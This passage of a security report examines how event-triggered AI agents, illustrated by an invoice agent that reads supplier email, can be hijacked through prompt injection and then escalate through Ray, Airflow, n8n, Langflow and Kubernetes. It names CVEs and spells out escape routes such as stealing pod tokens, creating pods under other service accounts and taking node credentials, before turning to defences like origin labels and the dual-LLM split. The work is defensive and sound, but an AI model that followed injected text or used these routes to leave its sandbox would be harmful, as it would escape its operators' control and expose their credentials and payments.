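An agent that can only fetch web pages is less dangerous, because many fetching tools can't send the type of request needed to submit a job. But it might still read the job history without a token, and the output of other jobs there may contain private data.

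The company can reduce the damage by sending code written by the model to a sandbox outside the cluster, with no token and no route to Ray's ports. It can also run agents that read strangers' text on a different cluster from agents that handle payments, as Ray's guide recommends for work that needs isolation. A second cluster costs more and may stand idle for part of the day, which removes some of the reason for using Ray. If the company can't afford a second cluster, it should at least keep tools that run code away from any agent that reads outside email.

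## What do Airflow and visual workflow builders expose?

A company may prefer Airflow to Ray when the agent is one step in a fixed sequence of work. Airflow stores the logins for the systems its workflows use. The ShadowRay attackers found passwords and cloud credentials on the machines they captured, but someone who takes over Airflow may find all the workflows' logins in one place.

### How a queue message starts a workflow

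An Airflow workflow is a Python file that defines a set of *tasks* and the order in which they run. Airflow calls it a Dag, short for directed acyclic graph, because the links between tasks run in one direction and never form a loop. The invoice company might write one task to fetch the email, one to run the agent and one to record the result.

Apache Airflow's *Architecture Overview* describes the programs involved:

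- The *scheduler* decides when each task runs.
- *Workers* run the tasks.
- The *Dag processor* reads the workflow files.
- The *triggerer* runs code that waits for something outside Airflow, so that a waiting task doesn't occupy a worker.
- The *API server* provides the web pages and the API, which together are Airflow's control interface.
- The *metadata database* stores the workflows and the state of every task.

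Airflow 3.0, released on 22 April 2025 according to slides from the Airflow Summit, can start a workflow from a queue message. Apache Airflow's *Event-driven scheduling* explains that a *watcher* in the triggerer monitors the queue. When a message arrives, the watcher marks an *asset* (a named piece of data) as updated, and the scheduler starts the workflows that depend on it. In an example from Astronomer, a company that hosts Airflow, the first task reads the message body. If the body is a supplier's email and the next task runs an agent, the supplier's text reaches the model.

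Airflow has a permission for starting workflows, but it applies only when someone starts one by hand or through the API. If a message queue triggers the workflow, anyone who can write to the queue can start it, so the broker's permissions determine who can start the agent.

A badly chosen trigger can also restart an agent repeatedly. Apache Airflow's documentation warns against triggers that wait for a lasting condition, such as the presence of a file in a storage bucket. The file is still there at the next check, so the workflow starts again. If the invoice agent used such a trigger, it would process the same invoice until somebody removed the file.

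### Every task can read every login

Airflow calls a stored login a *connection*, which can hold a system's address, a user name, a password and extra settings. The invoice company might have connections to its mail service, finance database and payment provider. According to Apache Airflow's *Managing Connections*, Airflow encrypts the passwords in its database. A company can also keep connections in environment variables or in an external secrets store such as HashiCorp Vault.

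Encryption protects a stolen copy of the database, but it doesn't restrict running tasks. Airflow gives each task a short-lived token for its internal API. According to Apache Airflow's *Airflow Security Model*, a task can use this token to read any connection or *variable* (a shared setting) and to start or reset runs of any workflow.

On Lambda, the company could give the invoice agent a role that opens only one folder. Airflow has no equivalent way to limit which connections a task can read. If the agent can run code inside its task, an attacker who steers the agent can fetch the payment provider's password, even if the invoice workflow never uses it. An experimental feature separates teams in Airflow's web pages and public API, but tasks from different teams still share connections.

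As on Ray, the company can keep the token away from the model's code by running that code in a separate sandbox. It can also run a second Airflow installation that holds only the logins the agent needs. Moving the passwords to an external store doesn't keep tasks from getting each other's passwords if Airflow still fetches any password for any task.

### Whom does Airflow trust?

Apache Airflow sets out what each kind of user can do and what the company has to trust them with.

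| User | What they can do |
|---|---|
| Deployment manager | Install and configure Airflow, with access to all its credentials |
| Workflow author | Run any Python code on the workers, the Dag processor and the triggerer, and change any workflow |
| Administrator | Grant permissions and change connections, which may allow them to run code on workers |
| Operations user | Nearly everything an administrator can do, except grant permissions and read audit logs |
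| Connection editor | Replace stored passwords but, since Airflow 3, not read them; may also be able to run code on workers |
| Regular user | View and edit workflows and runs, and read task logs |
| Viewer | Read workflows and task logs |

Airflow doesn't inspect or sandbox the code that authors submit, and its developers reject reports that only show an author running code. What the code can affect depends on where Airflow runs it. With the simplest setup, tasks run on the scheduler's machine and can interfere with the whole installation. With Celery, tasks share workers and can affect each other. With Kubernetes, each task gets its own *pod*, a separate group of containers.

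None of the roles in Airflow's security model fits an agent that runs Python code written by a model. Within its task, the agent has the powers of a DAG author. A company can review a DAG author's code before installing it, but not code that the model writes during a run, and a supplier's email may have influenced that code.

The deployment manager has to protect everything around Airflow. The main duties are to:

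1. Keep Airflow away from untrusted users on the internet, require logins and encrypt the traffic between its parts.
2. Arrange a review of workflow files before they go live, because Airflow provides no tool for this.
3. Give each part only the secrets it needs. Workers need neither the database password nor the key that signs the tasks' tokens.
4. Run a separate Dag processor and triggerer for each team, if the teams don't fully trust each other.

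*Who Let the DAGs Out?*, a 2026 study by the security company Reflectiz, found that Airflow workers connect to the API server over unencrypted HTTP by default. Anyone who can watch that traffic can copy a token and use it. If the signing key is weak, an attacker can also forge a token for a task that never existed and use it to read stored secrets. Apache Airflow recommends using a pair of keys, so that the API server can check tokens without holding the key that signs them.

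Reflectiz calls this division of duties defensible because Airflow can't detect whether it is running on a laptop or in a locked-down cluster. The Apache Airflow project conceded in an unusual advisory (CVE-2025-66236) that the duties had been unclear before version 3.2.0, which came with fuller documentation.

### How many installations are open to the internet?

*Misconfigured Airflows Leak Thousands of Credentials from Popular Services* (Fishbein, 2021), written for the security company Intezer, describes unprotected Airflow installations in finance, health, media and other industries. Most ran versions older than 2.0, which came out in December 2020 and required a login for every API operation. Companies had most often written passwords directly into their workflow code, and next most often into variables. Fishbein also found credentials in logs, configuration files and the extra settings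 of connections. She did not count the installations.

In 2026, Or Sahar of Reflectiz looked again, searching Shodan for the title of the page that lists Airflow's workflows. By default, only version 1 shows this page to visitors who haven't logged in. The search returned 178 results, but only "a handful" of real production installations remained after she removed the honeypots. Oligo did not correct its count of Ray servers for honeypots.

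The handful Sahar found is more like a lower limit, because her search would miss newer installations that still accept a default password such as "admin". She couldn't test for those without logging in uninvited. We also can't tell from her count whether exposure has fallen since 2021, because Fishbein gave no total to compare it with.

The few installations she found held valuable data:

- One gave anybody the credentials for a company's QuickBooks accounts, with access to its invoices, customers and bank transactions.
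- On another, an intruder had left a script that listed files on internal servers, which outsiders couldn't reach directly.
- A third belonged to a ticket-pricing service with more than 30 clients. Its logs contained valid ticket barcodes, which a thief could have copied and sold. Sahar only looked at what was visible, and the server has since gone offline.

Reflectiz also used Shodan data from July 2026 to examine the brokers that pass tasks to Airflow's workers. Of 211 Redis brokers, 198 answered without a login. None of about 2,600 exposed copies of Flower, a program for monitoring Celery, required a login. Reflectiz doesn't explain how it linked the brokers to Airflow, and some may serve other Celery programs.

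Many companies also lack the protections of Airflow 3. Version 2 made up 55% of Airflow's roughly 22 million downloads in August 2026. Its workers connect directly to the database and hold the key that decrypts the passwords stored there. Reflectiz attributes version 2's continued use to difficult upgrades, after which some workers could no longer log in to the new API server and their tasks stopped running.

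### Secrets that users with limited rights could read

Airflow *masks* secrets by replacing them with asterisks before displaying them. In 2026, the Apache Airflow project published several advisories about secrets that Airflow failed to mask. The table also includes a later one from CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65017* (2026), an entry in a Croatian vulnerability database.

| What leaked | Who could read it | Fixed in |
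|---|---|---|
| Arguments that a waiting task hands to the triggerer, such as an API key (CVE-2026-49487) | Users allowed to view that workflow's tasks | 3.3.0 |
| Keys and connection strings for Azure Service Bus, Microsoft's message broker (CVE-2026-25219) | Users allowed to view connections, and possibly readers of the logs | 3.1.8 |
| The address of a team's Celery broker, including its password (CVE-2026-65017) | Viewers allowed to read the configuration, if several teams share the installation | 3.3.1 |
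| Credentials for the external secrets store (CVE-2026-48892) | Users allowed to read the configuration | 3.3.0 |
| Credentials in a connection's extra settings, such as a Slack webhook address (CVE-2026-45192) | Users allowed to view connections | 3.2.2 |

Each leak required a login, but some could let a read-only user make changes. A viewer with the broker's password could plant tasks. The secrets-store credentials might give access to secrets that Airflow never uses. The leak of arguments matters particularly for agents, because a task that waits for a slow model or tool may include its API key in the arguments it passes to the triggerer.

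Airflow decides what to mask largely by field name. It hid a field called "password" but showed one called "webhook_url", the name used in Airflow's own Slack documentation. Sahar, who found CVE-2026-45192, used an exposed webhook URL to post a fake alert in a Slack channel. The team's broker address leaked because the check didn't recognise a setting's name with the team's name in front of it, so companies that had installed 3.3.0 to fix the other leaks were still exposed. Adding names to the list won't protect future fields with other names, so it is safer to keep secrets out of settings that users can view, and to replace any that have appeared there.

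Reflectiz found that Airflow's default viewer role can't open connections or variables but can read the source code of every workflow, including any passwords written into it. The Airflow project treats this as intended behaviour.

Two other Apache Airflow advisories concern actions rather than secrets. Airflow 3.1 introduced tasks that wait for a person's approval, a useful safeguard for an agent that makes payments. But in versions 3.1.0 to 3.1.7, any running task could approve or reject another task's request (CVE-2026-30911). An attacker who could run code through the invoice agent could have approved a payment that another agent had submitted for review. Version 3.1.8 fixed this.

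The other flaw let outsiders log in as administrators. Airflow's login through Microsoft's Azure AD, part of an add-on that manages users, didn't check the signature on the identity token by default (CVE-2026-59243), so an attacker could forge one. Kafka's token login had the same flaw. Version 3.7.3 of the Airflow add-on fixes the Azure AD login.

### A one-click takeover of Amazon's managed Airflow

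Companies can leave the installation of Airflow to a cloud provider, for example by using Amazon's Managed Workflows for Apache Airflow. Tenable's *FlowFixation* describes how one click could have given an attacker control of a customer's Airflow web page in that service.

A website recognises a logged-in user by a *session cookie*, a random value that the browser sends with each request. Amazon's service gave such a cookie to any visitor, and it kept the same value after the visitor logged in. An attacker could use this in four steps:

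1. The attacker asks the victim's Airflow page for a session cookie, which doesn't yet give access to anything.
2. The victim opens a link to the attacker's page, hosted on another Amazon service whose address also ends in "amazonaws.com". The page stores the attacker's cookie in the victim's browser for all addresses with that ending.
3. The page sends the victim to Airflow's login. If the victim is already signed in to AWS, the login succeeds automatically and makes the attacker's cookie valid.
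4. The attacker, who knows the cookie's value, uses it to enter Airflow as the victim.

The attacker could then read connections and start workflows, and in some circumstances run code. Browsers refuse the cookie in step 2 if the shared ending is on the Public Suffix List, which records domains under which unrelated parties have their own addresses. Amazon had listed the domains for its storage buckets but not those for Airflow.

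AWS fixed the flaw in September 2023, according to SC Media's *AWS fixes 1-click Apache Airflow session hijack flaw*. AWS told reporters that the flaw was not trivial to exploit, according to SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability Allowed Takeover of AWS Apache Airflow Service*. AWS and Microsoft also added missing domains to the list. Google's managed Airflow uses a domain that Tenable found missing, but Google decided the problem wasn't severe enough to track as a security bug.

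### When an event's text becomes a command

An attacker can sometimes run code through Airflow without logging in or influencing a model. Airflow lets authors put placeholders in a task's settings and fills them in just before the task runs. One common type of task runs a shell command, which is a line of text that the operating system's command interpreter carries out. Suppose the invoice workflow puts the supplier's reference number into a command that files the invoice:

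1. The reference arrives with the event, so the supplier chooses it.
2. Airflow replaces the placeholder with the reference.
3. The shell receives the finished line and can't distinguish the author's part from the supplier's.
4. If the reference contains a character that separates commands, the shell runs the text after it as a second command, with the worker's permissions.

Airflow's documentation used to show this pattern without a warning. Two Apache Airflow advisories, CVE-2026-30898 and CVE-2026-42252, refer to the same correction of that page. Upgrading Airflow brings the corrected page but doesn't change workflows that people copied from the old one, so companies have to search their own code for the pattern.

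Airflow's developers normally hold workflow authors responsible for unsafe input, unless Airflow's own documentation recommends the unsafe pattern. In the two advisories, the attacker is a user with permission to start the workflow. If a queue starts the workflow, an outsider may not need an account, because the unsafe input can arrive in a supplier's email.

Workflow authors can prevent the attack by quoting the value so that the shell treats it as plain text, or by accepting only the characters a reference number should contain, such as digits. In Python, the program should pass the value to a function as an argument and never insert it into code to be run. Model output needs the same care, as Wang and colleagues showed with their Prompt-to-Script attacks.

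Several Airflow tasks that copy files out of Google Cloud Storage built the destination path from the file's name, so a name containing "../" could make Airflow write outside the intended folder (CVE-2026-49297 and CVE-2026-49818). The attacker needed only permission to upload to the bucket, which a company might well give to suppliers.

### Builders that answer the public directly

n8n and Langflow let people create workflows by connecting boxes on a screen, with little or no code. In the invoice example, one box would receive the email through a webhook, another would call a model, and a third would reply. Often a single server answers the public webhook, stores the credentials for every connected service and runs the steps. Airflow's developers advise against exposing it to untrusted users, but a builder that receives webhooks has to accept some requests from outside. A webhook signature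 protects the workflow behind it, but not the server's other addresses.

Langflow had two flaws that let outsiders run code without a login:

- Before version 1.3.0, one address checked whether Python code that a user had typed was valid. The check itself ran parts of the code, because Python evaluates some parts of a function as soon as it reads the definition (CVE-2025-3248). CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in May 2025.
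- Before version 1.9.0, a visitor who opened a publicly shared workflow could send a replacement definition containing their own Python code, and Langflow would run it (CVE-2026-33017). CISA listed this one in March 2026.

The second flaw shows that the security of a public address depends heavily on what input it accepts. The owner had agreed to let strangers run one workflow, but Langflow let them supply a different one.

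n8n's CVE-2026-21858 affected web forms that accept uploaded files. The server didn't check that a request really contained an upload, so an attacker could name a file already on the server, and n8n would treat it as the uploaded one. If the workflow then returned the file's contents, for example through a chatbot that answers questions about documents, the attacker could read n8n's database and encryption key. With these they could forge an administrator's session and run commands. The attack needed a suitable form, so not every n8n server was open to it. Version 1.121.0 fixed the flaw.

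Another n8n flaw, CVE-2025-68613, resembles the problem with Airflow's templates. Users can write short expressions that n8n evaluates when it fills in a box's settings. A logged-in user with permission to edit workflows could write one that escaped n8n's restrictions and ran code on the server.

Reflectiz searched only for Airflow, so its counts don't show how many visual workflow builders are exposed. A company that uses one of these builders should let outsiders reach only the webhook addresses and keep the editor and the rest of the API on a private network. This would have kept outsiders from exploiting the first Langflow flaw, but not the form flaw in n8n, because the form has to be public.

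## Which Kubernetes settings let an agent's job spread beyond its container?

Ray, Airflow and the visual builders can all run on Kubernetes, where a company can give each agent run its own container. If a supplier's email hijacks one run, the container should keep the attacker away from everything else. That protection depends on several settings, and most of the important ones are permissive by default.

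### The parts of a cluster

A Kubernetes cluster is a group of machines, called *nodes*, that run programs in containers. A container gives a program its own files and a restricted view of the machine, but ordinary containers on a node share the node's *kernel*, the core of its operating system. Kubernetes starts containers in groups of one or more, called *pods*. Administrators divide a cluster into *namespaces*, which group pods with their settings and *secrets* (stored passwords and keys).

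The *API server* is the cluster's control interface. Requests to create, change or read anything in the cluster go to it, and it checks the caller's roles. A program in a pod usually identifies itself by a *service account*, the identity the pod runs under inside the cluster. If the roles allow the request, *admission control* checks what would be created and can still refuse it. On each node, a program called the *kubelet* then starts the pods.

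Suppose the invoice company runs its invoice agent in a namespace called "finance". The payments agent runs there too, under a different service account.

### How an event starts a pod

A Kubernetes CronJob creates a *job* at set times, and the job runs in one or more pods until it finishes. To run work from a queue, many companies add KEDA, an open-source program that watches queues and other event sources. KEDA's *Scaling Jobs* recommends jobs for long-running work, which suits agents. When a message arrives, KEDA creates a job, whose pod fetches a single message, processes it and ends.

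Knative, another add-on, starts pods when web requests arrive and removes them when traffic stops. Argo Events uses an EventSource to receive events and a Sensor to determine what to start.

In each case a separate component creates the pod, so the agent doesn't need permission to create anything. A developer who writes a listener by hand can easily lose this advantage by running the listener and the agent under the same service account.

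The listening component itself can hold very broad rights. According to RBAC Atlas, an automated catalogue of the permissions that Kubernetes packages request, the main program of KEDA 2.19.0, called the operator, may create and delete jobs in any namespace, read every type of object and list every secret in the cluster. RBAC Atlas rates four of the operator's 40 permissions critical, based on what they allow rather than on any attack. Some of this access has a purpose, since KEDA may need a queue's password to see how many messages are waiting. KEDA also watches every namespace by default, according to package settings published by Chainguard, a container image supplier.

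An attacker is unlikely to take over the KEDA operator through a supplier's email, because KEDA normally only counts messages and the agent reads them. The people who write trigger definitions are a more realistic threat, as two flaws from 2025 show.

- In Argo Events, anyone who defined an EventSource or Sensor could also customise the pod that ran it. NVD's *CVE-2025-32445 Detail* explains that the author could set the pod's command, security settings and attached folders. A person allowed only to define triggers could therefore gain privileged access to the node and the cluster. Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2025) lists versions before 1.9.6 as affected.
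- KEDA lets a trigger log in to HashiCorp Vault with a token that it reads from a file. It didn't check the file's location properly, so someone who could write the login settings could name a different file and obtain its contents. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68476* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw high. KEDA fixed it in versions 2.17.3 and 2.18.3.

The KEDA operator's own token would have been an obvious file to steal, given the operator's rights. Both entries record flaws rather than attacks, but they are a reason to treat permission to write a trigger as a powerful right, as with AgentForger in ChatGPT.

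### Five ways out of a hijacked pod

If an email leads the invoice agent to run an attacker's code in its container, the table shows what the attacker could try next. It also compares Kubernetes' defaults with those of the managed Kubernetes services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

| Way out of the pod | What blocks it | Default in Kubernetes | Default in the managed services |
|---|---|---|---|
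| Call the API server with the pod's token | Turning off the automatic token | Every pod gets a token | The same |
| Create pods or read secrets | Narrow roles and separate namespaces | A new service account has neither right, but packages often grant them | The same |
| Start a privileged pod or open the node's folders | An enforced pod security level | No restriction | Mostly the same, but Google's Autopilot mode refuses privileged pods |
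| Take the node's cloud credentials | Blocking the node's metadata address | No restriction | Depends on the service and type of node |
| Connect to other pods | Network policies | No restriction | The customer has to write the policies |

### The token in every pod

Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods* explains that the kubelet puts a token for the pod's service account in a file inside the container. If the developer doesn't choose an account, Kubernetes assigns the namespace's default one. An attacker's code running in the container can read the file and call the API server as the agent.

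How much access this gives depends on the account's roles. The default account can do very little unless somebody has given it extra rights, which administrators sometimes do to get a program working. Every pod in the namespace that uses the default account then gets those rights.

Since version 1.22, Kubernetes has used tokens that expire and that stop working 60 seconds after the pod's deletion time. Even if an agent runs in a new pod for each event, its token can outlast the job, because Kubernetes usually keeps a finished job's pod until a person or a clean-up rule deletes it. Expiry may not help much either, since the sample token in the Kubernetes guide expires 365 days after it is issued. An attacker who copies such a token could still use it long after the agent has finished, so the company should delete finished pods promptly.

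The simpler remedy is not to give the pod a token. The invoice agent needs the finance files, a mail service and a model, and none of these requires the Kubernetes API. Setting `automountServiceAccountToken` to false on the service account or the pod stops the kubelet from adding the token. A security benchmark for Google's managed Kubernetes service, reproduced by Trend Micro, recommends this for every pod that doesn't need the API.

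### Why creating pods amounts to using every identity

Some agents do need the API, for example to start a helper in a pod of its own. If the invoice agent's role lets it create pods in the finance namespace, the attacker can become the payments agent:

1. The attacker uses the invoice agent's token to ask the API server for a new pod, and names the payments agent's service account in the request.
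2. The API server checks that the invoice agent may create pods. It doesn't check whether the invoice agent may use the payments account.
3. The kubelet starts the pod and puts the payments account's token in it.
4. The attacker's code in the new pod reads that token and calls the API server as the payments agent.

AWS guards against a similar trick with its PassRole permission, which Kubernetes' role system lacks. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* states that the right to create workloads in a namespace also grants the API access of every service account there. If the namespace has service accounts *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the agent's effective rights are

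effective rights = R(agent) ∪ R(*s*₁) ∪ … ∪ R(*s*ₙ)

Here the attacker gets everyone's combined rights, whereas a safe design would allow only actions that both the agent and the sender are permitted to take. The new pod can also mount the namespace's secrets, configuration and storage volumes, so denying the agent permission to read secrets does little if it can still create pods.

Turning off automatic tokens for the payments account doesn't prevent this, because a pod's own setting overrides its account's. The attacker can turn the token back on in the request to create the pod. Pod security levels don't prevent it either, because the new pod can comply with them.

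Permission to create jobs is as powerful as permission to create pods, since Kubernetes creates the pods for each job. KEDA's operator can create jobs in every namespace, so someone who controlled it could use any service account in the cluster.

Several other permissions have more power than their names suggest:

- Permission to *list* secrets reveals their contents, even without permission to open one by name.
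- Permission to create tokens for service accounts lets the holder obtain a token directly, without starting a pod.
- Permission to *get* a resource called `nodes/proxy` sounds like a right to read, but gives access to the kubelet, which can run commands in any pod on the node. These commands bypass admission control and the cluster's audit log.

Monitoring tools have often needed access to `nodes/proxy`. Techzine's *Kubernetes v1.36 enhances security and AI support* reports that administrators can now grant access to individual parts of the kubelet instead. An administrator who approves a package with permission to "get" all resources, such as KEDA's operator, also gives it access to `nodes/proxy`.

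The Kubernetes documentation describes the boundaries within a namespace as weak and recommends separating work that needs different levels of trust. The invoice company should therefore move the payments agent to its own namespace. If the invoice agent must start helpers, they can run in a third namespace with no valuable accounts or secrets, and the agent's role should apply only there. It would be safer still if the agent asked a small program to start each helper, as with a job on Ray. The program would build the request from a fixed template, so the attacker couldn't choose the helper's account.

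### Privileged pods and the node's folders

A *privileged* container has almost the same powers as a program running directly on the node. A pod can also mount a folder from the node's disk. Either can give an attacker control of the node and access to the tokens of all the pods running there. If the KEDA operator runs on the same node as the invoice agent, those include the operator's token. Kubernetes recommends keeping pods with powerful accounts away from nodes that run untrusted pods.

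An administrator can block dangerous pods with Pod Security Admission, a form of admission control built into Kubernetes. Kubernetes' *Pod Security Admission* describes three levels. "Privileged" allows everything, "baseline" blocks known ways to gain extra privileges, and "restricted" requires stricter settings. For each namespace, the administrator chooses a level and whether Kubernetes rejects, records or warns about pods that break its rules.

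Pod Security admission has been stable since Kubernetes 1.25, but it blocks nothing by default. According to Kubernetes' *Enforce Pod Security Standards by Configuring the Built-in Admission Controller*, the default level for a namespace without a label is "privileged". Some distributions set a stricter default. Talos Linux, an operating system for Kubernetes, enforces "baseline" except in the namespace for the cluster's own components, according to its *Pod Security* page.

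An administrator who turns enforcement on should know about these details:

- Kubernetes rejects the pod, not the job that asks for it. If KEDA creates a job with a forbidden setting, the API server accepts the job but the agent never starts, and the message stays on the queue. The administrator needs an alarm for this.
- Exempting a controller, the part of Kubernetes that creates pods for jobs, also exempts everyone who can create a job.
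- Someone who can edit a namespace's labels can lower its level.
- Someone who can create storage volumes can make one from a folder on the node, so only trusted administrators should have that right.

Even a pod that passes these checks can contain a program running as *root*, the Linux user with full privileges. The node's kernel normally treats root in the container as root on the node, so a program that escapes through a kernel flaw or a badly chosen folder shared from the node controls the node. A *user namespace* maps root in the container to an ordinary user on the node. Kubernetes' *User Namespaces* adds that the kubelet never gives two pods on a node the same range of users, so an escaped program doesn't run as the same user as programs in neighbouring pods.

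Kubernetes (2026) declared user namespaces stable in version 1.36, ten years after the first proposal, and has published demonstrations in which they mitigated flaws rated high in severity. They remain off unless the pod's author sets `hostUsers` to false, and they need recent supporting software, such as version 2.0 of containerd, a program that runs containers. The next version of Kubernetes, 1.37, came out on 26 August 2026, according to Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending August 23, 2026* (2026).

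### The node's cloud credentials

In a cloud, a node is usually a virtual machine with its own cloud role, which it needs for tasks such as downloading container images. The node gets the role's credentials from the instance metadata service. Unless something blocks the metadata address, a program in any pod on the node can request the same credentials and use them to reach cloud resources outside the cluster, however little the pod's service account allows.

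On AWS, an administrator can limit how many network hops the metadata service's response may travel. A limit of one keeps the response from reaching pods on the ordinary pod network, which are one hop further away than the node. Google's Autopilot mode gives pods a replacement metadata service that supplies the pod's own identity instead of the node's. Google customers who manage their own nodes have to check whether they have turned this on, and Microsoft customers should test whether a pod can reach the metadata address. A network policy can also block pods from reaching that address.

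The company can give each pod its own cloud role with only the rights it needs. It also has to block the pod's access to the node's credentials, because the pod could otherwise use those instead of its own role.

### The open pod network

By default, Kubernetes lets every pod connect to every other pod, in any namespace. The hijacked invoice agent therefore needs no Kubernetes permission to try connecting to the payments agent's web address, a Redis broker without a password or a Ray dashboard. A *network policy* lists the connections that a group of pods may make or accept, but some network software ignores these policies without an error message. Policies often select pods by their namespace's labels, so anyone who can edit those labels may gain access to protected services.

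IngressNightmare, a set of flaws that the security company Wiz disclosed in March 2025, shows how much an open pod network can matter. The flaws were in ingress-nginx, a widely used program that directs outside web traffic to the right pods. The attack used the program's admission controller, which checks proposed routing rules before Kubernetes accepts them. It didn't involve webhook calls, though these may well pass through ingress-nginx.

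An attacker would normally need permission to create a routing rule to exploit the checker in ingress-nginx, but Kubernetes (2025) warned that the most serious flaw, CVE-2025-1974, let anything on the pod network exploit it without credentials, with a good chance of taking over the cluster. In many companies, other machines in the same cloud network, or even anyone on the office network, could reach the pod network. According to Wiz's *IngressNightmare*, attackers could have read the secrets in every namespace. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10, and ingress-nginx 1.12.1 fixed it the same day.

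Wiz estimated that about 43% of cloud environments were vulnerable. Techzine's *An ‘IngressNightmare’ haunts Kubernetes clusters* reports that more than 6,500 clusters exposed the checker to the internet, so an attacker could have reached it without first hijacking a pod. Security researchers told CyberScoop at the time that they knew of no attacks.

An agent that could make web requests inside an unpatched cluster would have been a good starting point for IngressNightmare, but the attack doesn't count as one on event-triggered agents because it didn't involve an event taking over a cluster. A network policy that blocked the agent from reaching the ingress-nginx admission controller would have helped, but turning off the agent's token would not have.

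### Where to run code that an agent wrote

Even with these five routes closed, the agent's code still shares a kernel with other pods. A company that lets a model write and run code has good reason to want stronger isolation. The table compares four ways to run that code.

| Environment | What separates the code from the node | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | Restrictions in the shared kernel | Little |
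| Container with a user namespace | The same restrictions, and root in the container isn't root on the node | Little, but it needs recent software |
| gVisor | A second kernel, written as an ordinary program, which handles the code's requests to the operating system | Slower file access and other system calls |
| Kata Containers | A small virtual machine with its own kernel | Memory for that kernel, and nodes that can run virtual machines |

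User namespaces used to make pods with large disks very slow to start, because Kubernetes had to change the owner of every file on an attached disk before a pod could use it. The Linux kernel can now translate the owners when it attaches the disk, which takes the same short time whatever the disk's size.

An attacker first has to break out of gVisor's own kernel or, with Kata Containers, out of the virtual machine. Both are much stronger barriers than an ordinary container, but neither is a guarantee, because flaws in such software turn up. gVisor suits code that mostly calculates, because that code makes few system calls. A coding agent that opens thousands of small files will slow down more.

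Agent Sandbox is a Kubernetes project for managing these environments. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* describes the project as an orchestrator that leaves isolation to gVisor or Kata Containers. Installing it without choosing one of them would presumably leave the agent in an ordinary container. According to Kata Containers, Agent Sandbox's developers planned from the start to support several kinds of isolation.

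Starting a new pod takes about a second (Kubernetes, 2026). Agent Sandbox can avoid this delay by keeping a *warm pool* of ready-to-use sandboxes. According to TechInformed, Google claims that its hosted version starts sandboxes in under a second, up to 90% faster than a cold start. *Kubernetes Agent Sandbox*, an unsigned online guide, reports that the system hands over 90% of sandboxes within 200 milliseconds. These figures don't include how much slower the agent's code runs after startup.

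A one-second delay matters in a live conversation but hardly matters for the invoice agent, because no supplier will notice whether a reply takes 33 seconds or 34. The company can therefore probably start a new sandbox for each email instead of keeping a warm pool.

Agent Sandbox can also pause an idle environment and resume it later where it left off. This saves money for an agent that works on one project for weeks, but it preserves whatever an attacker left there, as a warm Lambda environment can.

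Like Lambda's microVMs, these sandboxes don't limit the permissions of the code inside them. The sandbox for the invoice agent's code should therefore have no token or secrets, and its network policy should let it exchange data only with the agent.

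## Which defences work across all these layers?

A sandbox confines the code that the invoice agent writes, but the agent's requests also travel outside the sandbox, through queues, other agents and cloud services. To cover the whole route, a defence has to accompany each request or check it wherever it becomes an action.

### Carrying the author's origin in every message

The webhook code is the first of the invoice company's programs to handle an email, and it still has the sender's address. It can record the sender in an *envelope*, a set of fields that accompanies every later message and that only ordinary code may fill in. The envelope lists the authors whose text the message contains or draws on, such as "supplier 4417" or "unknown sender", and identifies the event that started the work. Each program signs the envelope it passes on, so someone who gains write access to the queue can't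 forge one.

When the agent reads another text, the surrounding code adds the text's author to the list. Before each tool call, the code limits the run to the rights that the agent and everyone on the list have in common. A run that has read an employee's note and a stranger's email has only the stranger's rights. If two suppliers are equally trusted but have different rights, a run that has read emails from both can't open either one's orders.

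This approach, information-flow control, dates from the 1970s. *SPA* (2026) applies it to agents by keeping two labels for everything the model has read. The confidentiality label records who may receive the information, and the integrity label records how far to trust it. Code checks each tool call against both. After the invoice agent has read one supplier's prices, the confidentiality label stops it from emailing them to a rival. The integrity label stops a stranger's email from determining which account receives a payment. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives the usual rule for combining labels, under which anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted.

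In adk-python, an envelope would have named the outsider as the author of the triage agent's comment, and the gate could have refused it. Origin records don't stop a supplier from lying about an amount, because suppliers are allowed to submit invoices. They also fail wherever a program drops them, for instance when an agent saves a summary in a shared document that has no author field. *APPA* (2026) marks the output of an unlabelled tool as unknown instead of assuming it is safe or hostile. A company that is still adding labels could treat unknown text as if a stranger had written it.

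The main drawback is lost function. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that strict labels can keep agents from finishing legitimate tasks, such as following outside documentation. It describes two controlled exceptions, *declassification*, which releases chosen sensitive information, and *endorsement*, which lets a program treat chosen untrusted data as trusted for one purpose. The invoice company could endorse an order number after ordinary code finds it among that supplier's open orders. Labelling individual values instead of the whole run also preserves more function. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), Agent-Sentry does this by tracking whether untrusted sources influenced the sensitive arguments of a tool call.

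Much of this research also assumes that a trusted user gives the agent its task. *Optimizing Agent Planning* makes that assumption, and *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) requires every action to trace back to an authenticated user's instruction. When a supplier's email triggers the agent, there is no such user, so the developer's standing instructions must take the place of the user's. The email may supply values for the task but never a new task.

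### Letting one model read and another act

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes Simon Willison's *dual LLM* pattern, which splits an agent into a privileged model that has the tools but never sees untrusted data, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted data but has no tools. An instruction in a supplier's email then reaches only the quarantined model, which can't act on it.

In the strict pattern, the acting model handles the reader's results without receiving their contents. A simpler version passes it a few *typed fields*, which are values that code has checked against a fixed format, such as a date or an eight-digit order number. An eight-digit number has 10⁸ possible values, so it carries at most 27 bits, which is too few for a useful instruction. A 500-character "remarks" field could hold a paragraph of instructions and would undo the separation.

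This design stops most attempts to steer the agent's tools, but an attacker might still get the reader to report the wrong amount or choose the wrong category, so later code has to check each value against the company's own records. The split also fails if both models share an execution identity, or if the reader can run code on the Ray cluster where the acting agent works.

This defence adds at least one more model call, which took a median of about 2.7 seconds in Sreenivasa's measurements. That delay hardly matters for invoices. The more serious problem is that a supplier's unusual question, or an explanation that two invoices cover one delivery, won't fit the fields, so somebody has to read the email. *Language-Based Agent Control* offers a less rigid alternative in which the reader keeps its tools, but code restricts the calls it can make after it has read untrusted data.

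### Deciding what is allowed outside the model

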